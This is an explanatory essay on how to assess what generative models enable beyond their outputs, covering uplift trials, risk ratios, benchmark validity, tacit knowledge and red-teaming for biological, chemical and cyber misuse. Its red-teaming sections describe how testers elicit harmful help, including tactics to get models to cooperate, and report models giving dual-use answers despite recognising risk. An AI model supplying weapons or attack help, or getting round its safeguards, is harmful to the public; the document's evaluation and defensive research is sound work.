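# How to assess what a generative model can do in the world beyond its outputs

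## What is being judged, and the terms needed

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, code or designs by following patterns in the material its developer trained it on. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, governments and independent researchers test these models to learn how useful they are and whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Much of this testing covers only what a model produces, so we need further evidence to say what anyone could achieve with it.

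A model can write a correct procedure for growing human cells in a dish, a routine laboratory skill, but a beginner who follows it line by line can still end up with dead cells. This is partly because the work needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put fully into words. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Beginners obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture from leading models, yet 13 of the 64 who attended nearly every session failed at it over eight weeks.

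### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that a model "can do" a thing, the sentence may mean any of the following:

1. The model can state how to do it.
2. The model can do it, by acting through tools.
3. A person can do it with the model and could not do it without.
4. Someone has done it.

Written tests provide evidence of whether a model can state how to do something. So does most red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful help or behaviour. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have used it.

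To find out whether a model can carry out a task rather than just describe it, testers have to connect it to tools and let it try. A model connected in this way is called an agent. Its outputs carry out actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and it sees the results before it continues. An agent may succeed where the same model fails a written question, because it can look up a missing fact or correct a mistake after an error message. It may also fail at a task that the model describes well, for instance by losing track of the plan halfway through.

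Testing a claim about what people can do with a model calls for a trial in which researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend running the model alone on the same task. Otherwise, a participant's success may mean only that they passed on a solution the model would have produced anyway.

Evidence that someone has done something with a model comes from records such as court cases, companies' reports of misuse and published laboratory results. These records can establish that the thing is possible, but they seldom establish that it would not have happened without the model. A fraudster who used a chatbot, for example, might have managed with a search engine. A lack of records is only weak evidence that something can't be done, because perhaps nobody tried it or nobody noticed.

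Researchers can also test a model's products directly. If a laboratory makes a protein from a model's design and the protein works, the design was right, which a written test cannot establish. The result does not show whether anyone without that laboratory and its staff could have made the protein.

None of these claims follows from another. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers of any AI model evaluation ask what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports.

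### Capability, conditions and safeguards

An output is whatever the model produces: text, code, an image, a design, or a command sent to a tool. A capability is what a model can achieve under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does so. These conditions include the tools, time, number of attempts and human help available. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem in one attempt. With 50 independent attempts, the same model's chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, which is useful to anyone who can recognise the right answer.

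Vaccaro and colleagues name further conditions that can change a result. Users may have had training with the model or long practice. Developers may have built software around it, given it more computing power while it answers, or trained it further on the subject. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look incapable, so a statement that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without a description of what the testers tried.

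Propensity, unlike capability, is how often a model does something when it could. Training and safeguards, the measures developers add to prevent harm, can change propensity without changing capability. For example, the AI company Anthropic sells one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the pair it announced in November 2026 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

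If Fable refuses a dangerous question, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the weights could produce. Testing an earlier version, Fable 5, could mislead in another way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards under which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics in Fable 5's place, so a test on those topics would partly have measured Opus 4.8.

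Anthropic took several of its weapons-related scores from a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual safeguards, after finding that refusals lowered the scores. Even that version occasionally refused. The capability hidden by refusals matters because safeguards can fail. Users find prompts that get around them, and thieves may steal the weights. But the version with safeguards is the right one to test for what ordinary customers can obtain today.

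Anthropic's document is a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the older name "model card". It also distinguishes a model from a system, which is one or more models together with other components such as a chat interface. Readers of a system card should check which version the developer examined in each test.

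### Threat models, baselines and uplift

A threat model is an explicit account of who would do what harm, by which steps, and with what resources. Anthropic works with two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon but has none of the world's few specialists who could guide it. A trial with students can help assess the danger from people with basic training, but it would be poor evidence about the well-resourced team, whatever its result.

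The threat model also guides the choice of baseline, which is the performance researchers compare a result against. The baseline may be experts' score on the same questions, or the success rate of beginners with only internet access. A model can outscore experts on a written test and still add little for a beginner who already has a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against using "baseline" more loosely to mean participants' own scores before they received the model. People improve with practice, so practice alone may explain a gain over their earlier scores.

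Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with access to a model and what they would achieve with their best alternative, which is usually a search engine, textbooks and ordinary software. If the comparison group could use only their own memories, the measured uplift would include help that a library already offers. Researchers cannot observe the same people both with and without the model at the same moment, so they assign participants to two groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average. They then use the results of the group without the model to estimate how the other group would have done without it.

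Other authors use "uplift" in ways that conflict with this, and *Principles and Guidelines* lists several. RAND, a policy research organisation, applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no people. In Anthropic's system card, uplift is a score that experts gave the model after working with it, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median score was 2. These scores are informed opinions about how much the model helps, not measured differences between people with the model and people without it.

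*Principles and Guidelines* also objects to the word "uplift", because it presupposes an improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair, since a confident wrong answer can set a beginner back by days, and access to a model may then leave people worse off. Most writing on dangerous capabilities still uses "uplift", and the word is convenient as long as the quantity can be zero or negative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it in a sense close to the one adopted here, defining an uplift study as a comparison between people's performance with an AI model or system and a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI.

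### Four kinds of validity

Researchers have standard terms for the ways a study can fail to support its conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes these terms from a 2002 work on experimental design by Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures.
- Internal validity is the degree to which the study can attribute a difference in results to the model rather than to something else.
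- External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models.
- Statistical validity is the degree to which the numbers, and the analysis of them, are good enough to support the conclusion.

Batalis gives an example of a gap in construct validity. In some tests, a model must find errors that the testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. A good score is not direct evidence that the model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed, although the two abilities may overlap. Internal validity suffers when members of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups. External validity is a constant worry in this field because models change quickly, and the results of even a careful trial may appear after the developer has replaced the model tested.

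Strength in one kind does not make up for weakness in another. A trial with 10,000 participants and flawless random assignment could measure precisely how much a model raises scores on a quiz about cell culture, but it would not show whether the participants could keep cells alive.

### How to read a risk ratio

Trials with people often report their main result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Suppose 100 people attempt a task with a model and another 100 attempt it with internet access only, and 30 succeed with the model and 20 without. The risk ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and the success rates differ by 10 percentage points.

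A reader needs both figures, because success rates of 3 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 also give a ratio of 1.5 but differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Some studies report an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group before comparing them. For success rates of 30% and 20%, the odds ratio is (30/70) / (20/80), or about 1.7, and a reader who mistakes it for a risk ratio will overestimate the effect.

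With only 100 people in each group, chance could account for much of the gap. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The usual calculation works with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, and its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from trial to trial, is

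√(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/20 − 1/100) ≈ 0.252.

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives an interval from about 0.92 to 2.46. A similar calculation for the difference between the groups gives one from about −2 to 22 percentage points.

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. This interval includes 1, but it also includes ratios that would mean a slight hindrance or a more than twofold gain. Reporting such a trial as showing "no uplift" would be a mistake, because the data are consistent with all three. In a larger trial, with 1,000 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 1.28 to 1.75 and exclude 1.

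The same caution applies to real trials with few successes. In Hong and colleagues' main comparison, 4 of 77 participants succeeded with the models and 5 of 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. The interval around that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success, even though the ratio alone suggests that they slightly lowered it.

The values an interval excludes can also be informative. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan a trial around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Both the invented interval and the one from Hong and colleagues lie well below five. Whether a doubling would already be too much depends on the threat model.

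The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But in a small trial, it can also occur by chance. If the true success rate without the model were 10%, a group of 20 people would still have no successes about one time in eight.

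## What written answers show about the ability to act

Written tests are quick and cheap, and they make up much of the published evidence on dangerous capabilities. Testers ask a model questions, mark its answers and often compare its score with human experts' scores. Whether a high score means that anyone could do what the answers describe depends on how knowledge that can be written down relates to skill, a question philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

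### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* from knowing *how* in a 1945 lecture and again in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing *that* means knowing a fact, such as that a bishop moves diagonally, and knowing *how* means having an ability, such as being able to play chess. Ryle pointed out that a person can have one without the other. A boy who recites every rule of chess does not know how to play unless he can make the moves, while another boy may have learned to play by watching and be unable to state the rules.

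Ryle argued against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. He replied that people can consult a rule well or badly, since they may pick one that does not fit the case. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, then choosing the right rule would require another rule, and so on without end. People must therefore be able to do some things well without first consulting a rule. Ryle still thought facts were useful, and wrote that a surgeon needs a great deal of medical science as well as aptitudes that come only from practice.

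Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the distinction between knowing how and knowing that in 2001. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to ride one. But they added that the rider must grasp this fact in a practical way, and that reading a statement of it is not enough. On both views, then, a person can give the right answer and still be unable to act, so the disagreement matters less for interpreting test scores than it first appears.

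Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, was interested in why so much skill never gets into books. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", a phrase people still quote. In his earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that to stay upright at a given angle of lean, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this, and learning it would not help anyone to ride. He also described a machine for blowing light bulbs that was imported into Hungary and failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

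The same thing happens in advanced science. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts how physicists in Moscow measured the quality of sapphire with a precision that laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce, and how mistrust grew between them over two decades. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied the dispute, attributed the delay in reproducing the measurements partly to missing tacit knowledge, even though the Western physicists were skilled and had the published papers.

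### Does lack of skill keep beginners from causing harm?

Many people find examples like these reassuring. They reason that a chatbot supplies text and laboratory work needs skill that text cannot convey, so a beginner with perfect instructions will still fail. Olvera makes this case about biological weapons in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures demand. Written protocols also rarely account for differences in water, equipment and materials between laboratories, so somebody has to adapt them. And a beginner may be unable to recognize wrong advice.

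SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation that tests AI models, published a reply in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They recount a common division into three types:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the feel of a tool.
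- Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team that has learned to work together.

They think danger is better judged by how long a skill takes to learn and whether a harmful outcome requires it. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol in order, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people suppose.

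Their evidence that beginners can learn such skills is that many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms. But most of those people had teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The learning times are credible estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than measurements.

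Still, the reply exposes a gap in the reassuring argument, because Ryle and Polanyi showed that skill needs practice but not that it needs much. Both sides agree that expert judgement is hard to acquire, but it is often weak tacit knowledge, which a language model could in principle put into words. Revill and Jefferson (2023) had already argued that information technology was eroding parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier. For instance, a video can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out.

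Missing skill and bad advice can also produce the same failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined transcripts from the bench trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of skill was not the only reason beginners failed.

### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

Laboratory work usually takes several steps, and all of them have to succeed. If there are five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The table shows how different kinds of help change that figure.

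| Situation | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% |
| Help makes one step certain | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |
| One retry at each step, after a visible failure | 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% |
| The same, but failure at one step is invisible | 0.96⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 68% |
| Failure shows only at the end, and the person repeats the whole chain once | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)² ≈ 55% |

The 96% is the probability that at least one of two attempts in a row succeeds. The probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

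A model that answers perfectly about a single step thus adds only eight percentage points, while one that helps people notice each failure and try again could add up to 49. Test makers therefore focus heavily on troubleshooting, and a well-written protocol is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice they often aren't, partly because people differ in skill. Suppose half of the people attempting the task succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but the share who finish all five steps rises to about 44%, because the skilled half usually gets through. Retries then help less, bringing the total to about 75% rather than 82%, because the less skilled half tends to fail again. In the extreme case, where 80% of people can do every step and 20% can do none, 80% finish and retrying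 makes no difference.

Materials also link the steps, because a poor product that goes unnoticed at one step lowers the odds of success at the next. A researcher who tests each step separately with fresh materials will therefore overestimate how often the whole procedure works. Advice can have a similar effect. If a model's description of the procedure is wrong, it may repeat the same bad suggestion after every failure, so a second attempt is unlikely to help.

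### What makes a test a measure of anything

A troubleshooting test is useful here only if its score reflects an ability to troubleshoot. A test that measures what it is meant to measure has construct validity. Psychologists have debated how to establish this for 70 years, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers.

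Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a concept such as reasoning gets its meaning from a web of relations, which they called a nomological network. A theory might predict that good reasoners also have good working memory, and that reasoning is only weakly related to emotional intelligence. If scores on a reasoning test fit those predictions, researchers have grounds to think the test measures reasoning.

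Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, argued that we should validate the conclusions people draw from a test rather than the test itself. On their account, someone who uses a score must set out the evidence and assumptions that connect the score to that use. A virology test might then support the claim that a model knows more than most students, but not the claim that it would help a beginner make a virus.

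In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury.

Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's standard asks too much for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into the workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. He finds Messick and Kane's approach helpful on how people use scores, but thin on what the tested ability is in the first place. He therefore recommends Cronbach and Meehl's network, with the following procedure:

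1. Define the ability as a set of narrower tasks and say how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a test for each task. Its questions should represent the task fairly, its scores should agree with those of independently made tests of the same task, and they should predict the real-world outcome of interest.
3. Combine the task scores and check whether they rise and fall with related abilities and stay independent of unrelated ones.
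4. Where the data and the theory disagree, revise one of them. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

Borsboom objects to any such scheme on the grounds that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real cause should produce correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary condition. He concedes that the best-developed networks describe human minds and may not fit models.

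Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests are likely to correlate across models, even if the tests have little in common. A correlation between a virology test and another biology test is therefore weak evidence that the virology test measures practical ability. It would be much stronger evidence if people working with higher-scoring models succeeded more often in the lab. Showing this would take several trials with models of different ability, and lab trials are slow and expensive.

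### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test of practical laboratory knowledge is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions on the fundamental, visual and tacit knowledge needed for virology lab work. Many concern experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so a score is direct evidence about ordinary virology and only indirect evidence about weapons.

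Each question comes with several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones. This makes guessing much less likely to succeed than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. A guesser would get a question with five true-or-false statements entirely right about 3% of the time (1 in 32), compared with 25% for a question with four options and one right answer.

All-or-nothing marking also exaggerates differences between test takers. Suppose again that each question has five statements, and that errors on them are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get 0.74⁵, or about 22%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 90% correctly will get about 59%. These hypothetical figures are close to the real scores of human experts and recent models, so a nearly threefold gap in scores could come from a far smaller gap in knowledge.

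SecureBio obtained the human baseline by having specialists answer the questions too, though often only a subset of them. Testers can then report what percentage of the experts a model outscored. In early 2025, VCT's creators reported that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of the virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own areas. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put the next model at about 54%. The newest result, about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%, is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published in December 2026.

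GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, such as spotting which statements merely sound correct. Such shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the score. Leaked questions are another possible explanation, which a later section discusses.

Percentiles depend on who sat the test and how many questions each person answered. On another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio also often leaves out questions that a model refused, which is sensible for estimating capability but can leave few questions to score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a related test on human pathogens, so its corrected score there rests on less than a tenth of the questions, and those may not be typical.

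### Choosing an answer, finding an error and saving an experiment

A model may recognise the right explanation in a list of options but fail to produce it unprompted, and a beginner in a laboratory has no such list. Open-answer tests remove this help but are harder to mark. World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess, and graders use a list of points that an answer must contain and points that it must not. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, higher than any human expert. The strong results of recent models therefore don't depend on having options to choose from.

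The subject of a question matters more. LAB-Bench, a large set of multiple-choice questions that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, covers tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. Its ProtocolQA section tests troubleshooting. The question writers took published protocols, altered them so that they would fail, and asked for the change that would fix them. OpenAI uses an open-answer version, which was still among the biological tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), alongside TroubleshootingBench, another test of the ability to repair protocols.

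A planted error is unusually easy to diagnose because something is known to be wrong, the mistake is somewhere in the text, and the question has an answer. When a real experiment fails, the protocol may be perfect and the fault may lie in an old bottle of reagent, a badly set machine or a step that the person forgot to mention. There may also be several faults at once. A beginner may not notice the detail that an expert would ask about, and the model cannot use that detail unless someone provides it.

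Test makers have tried to make their questions more like real failures. For the o1 system card, OpenAI assembled 50 open-ended questions from troubleshooting that virologists and molecular biologists had done in their own careers. It chose problems whose solutions were not widely available. The o1 models beat the older GPT-4o by at least 11%. But an expert had already worked out what mattered in each case and written it into the question.

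Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* (a company's test, unrelated to LAB-Bench) from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An agent received the records as they stood at a certain moment, with no guidance on which parts were important, and had to commit to the next step. Graders checked its plan against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval, 34% to 48%). The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which recalls Ryle's distinction between knowing a rule and seeing when it applies.

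The low score also needs careful interpretation, because it measures agreement with one laboratory's decision, and another competent scientist might have decided differently. But it concerns a skill that VCT hardly tests, and the model that received it scored about 58% on VCT, well above the expert baseline.

Developers have begun to acknowledge the same gap. OpenAI observed, when introducing LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks written by working scientists, that many existing tests consist of structured questions with clean reference answers and often fail to show whether a model can contribute to research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built from the charts and images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. OpenAI's alternative, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks on raw data. Such tests imitate laboratory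 thinking better, but they still assess only what a model produces on a screen.

### How well test makers justify their tests

Weak links between a test and the ability it is meant to measure are common well beyond biology. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks, or standard tests, presented at six leading conferences. They narrowed 46,114 articles to 445 by keyword and with a language model's help, and 29 experts then examined those 445.

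The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but researchers disagree about nearly half (47.8%) of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. About 38% drew on human exams or other existing sources, which can have limits that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers.

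Claims based on these scores were often poorly supported. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, while 32.4% compared models with humans and 31.2% compared the results with a more realistic setting. Readers most need that last comparison to judge whether a score supports a claim about action.

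The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and covers conference papers, so it does not assess VCT or the developers' private tests. VCT does better than most on some of these points, since it has an expert baseline and SecureBio reports the uncertainty of its scores. But it shares the most important weakness, because it tests answers to questions about experiments rather than the ability to carry them out.

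### Predicting results that nobody has published

For most written tests, experts agreed on the correct answers, but OpenAI's Bio-Probe takes its answers from experiments. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made the results public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result will support the hypothesis.

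A model can't have memorised an unpublished result, and a plausible but wrong theory of the experiment tends to produce wrong predictions. Asking for probabilities also lets testers check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting support for the hypothesis as 1 and lack of support as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a confident mistake, such as 90% for a hypothesis that fails, scores 0.81.

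The test's main weakness is its small size. If each of the 21 results counted as one yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. A model could also do well by always predicting success if most of the hypotheses turned out to be correct. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

A good score on a larger version would be evidence that a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing. That help could save a capable team months of work, so the score is relevant to threat models that involve well-resourced groups. It is much less relevant to threat models that involve beginners, who have to get known procedures to work and do not need to choose among new ideas.

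### Why a failed test is more informative than a passed one

If a model cannot answer basic questions about a procedure even when testers try hard to get its best performance, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through that procedure. Failure on a written test was therefore an easy and reasonable way to rule out some kinds of danger, and it was often enough for early language models. Passing shows only that the model has relevant knowledge. To carry out the procedure, a user must also, among other things, ask the right questions and have materials, manual skill and enough attempts.

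An example with invented numbers shows how differently a pass and a failure can change an estimate of danger. Suppose someone thinks, before any test, that there is a 20% chance a model could give dangerous help. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass half the time. After a failure, the estimated chance of danger falls from 20% to about 2%. After a pass, it rises only to about 32%. If harmless models also passed 95% of the time, the estimate would stay at 20% after either result.

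Leading models have moved towards that last situation. They outscore the experts on many knowledge tests, so the failures that were once informative are now rare. Failure is also less reassuring than it used to be, since a model may fail only because it lacks tools, refuses or holds back. For weaker models, failure is still evidence of inability, provided that the testers allowed for these other causes.

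Developers therefore treat a pass as a reason for precaution. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI decided both GPT-6.2 models meet its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz also notes that scores on the tests for that threshold had slipped slightly since the previous model. SecureBio found small gains on some of its tests and small losses on others. When models already score far above experts on a test, a change of a few points does not show whether a beginner would get any further in the lab with the newer model.

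## Red-teaming by testers who try to obtain harmful help

Red-teamers ask a model for harmful help and keep trying if it refuses, whereas SecureBio kept overtly hazardous material out of its virology test. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes four steps in most exercises with generative models. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can reduce that behaviour and test later models.

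Red-teaming is better suited to finding faults than to measurement. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often use the term as if red-teaming measured a specific aspect of a model's performance. A team that obtains one dangerous reply has found a fault, but it does not know how often the fault occurs or how much the reply would help anyone. To learn that, the organisers have to make several decisions before testing begins.

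### How an exercise runs

The threat model comes first because it determines what the testers should ask for. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains the procedure used by Scale, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Scale's testers work from a written list of eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance (studying a target) to data theft.

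The organisers then choose testers. An expert knows what to ask for and can tell a correct answer from one that is merely plausible. In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. He was alarmed when its answers explained how to plan a massacre, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). But an expert may obtain help that a beginner would not know how to request, and may fill gaps in an answer without noticing them. Testers without expertise give a better idea of what a beginner would receive, although someone else then has to judge the answers.

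The organisers also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards, to learn what a customer could obtain, or without them, to learn what the weights could produce. The route of access matters too, because a company may suspend the account of a customer who keeps asking for dangerous things, while testers with a private connection to the model may never face suspension.

Before testing starts, the organisers must decide what counts as a violation. Topic is a poor guide, because an explanation of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) has the same topic as a working piece of ransomware, but only the working software can shut down a hospital. Scale therefore gives each conversation two scores. Graders score the request before they read the reply, since a dangerous reply makes an ordinary question look malicious. They then score the reply by how much the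 user would still have to supply. A user who receives working ransomware still has to find a target, and one who receives only an explanation also has to write the code.

Together, the two scores determine how serious a finding is. If a model writes a working scanner for someone who asked to check their own code, Scale counts that as a medium finding. It counts the same scanner as critical if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, because several partial answers may add up to a complete tool. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders.

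Scale calls the score for the reply "capability uplift", but like the expert scores in Anthropic's system card, it is an informed opinion.

The last step is to find out whether the help would work. Testers can run attack code against a practice network, and Scale recommends letting the model write and run code as an agent before security experts judge what it has built. For a biological weapon or a bomb, testers usually have to rely on experts who read the answer. Readers can overrate an answer because it is confident and well organised. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a checklist from a website on AI risk management, sensibly calls for at least two graders who know the field and a definition of "viable" written before the test.

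### Whether the model answers and whether the answer is any good

A single exercise can measure both propensity (whether the model answers) and capability (whether its answers are correct). Reports often give one figure that mixes the two.

Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 80 and answers 20, and experts judge 15 of the answers correct. The testers therefore got usable help on 15% of their requests, which is a fair description of the product as tested. Without safeguards, the model might have answered anywhere from 15 to 95 of the requests correctly, because the test doesn't show how it would have answered the 80 it refused. Its 75% accuracy on the 20 it answered may not apply to those 80, since the answered requests were probably milder and may have been easier or harder than the rest.

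Scale examined both questions in chemistry, with advice from a US government centre for AI standards. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of 600 "dual-use" questions, which chemists wrote so that each could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. More than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%.

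The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and gave a substantive answer anyway. Across models, recognising a risk was only weakly connected with refusing. The models' ratings of how serious each risk was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will refuse when it recognises a risk, or that it will recognise which risks are serious.

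DualChem also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one, a gain of 16 percentage points (a risk ratio of 1.5). With help, they did about as well as the average model alone and much worse than the best one. They may have mostly passed on the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Scale's test of cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse to six models. The prompts used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and each was a single message with no follow-up. Another language model marked a reply as a violation if the reply served an attack and was specific enough to act on.

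The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1% (at most 18 prompts). With this many prompts, chance would move the 44% by only about two percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the gap between the open-weight model and the closed ones on this set of prompts.

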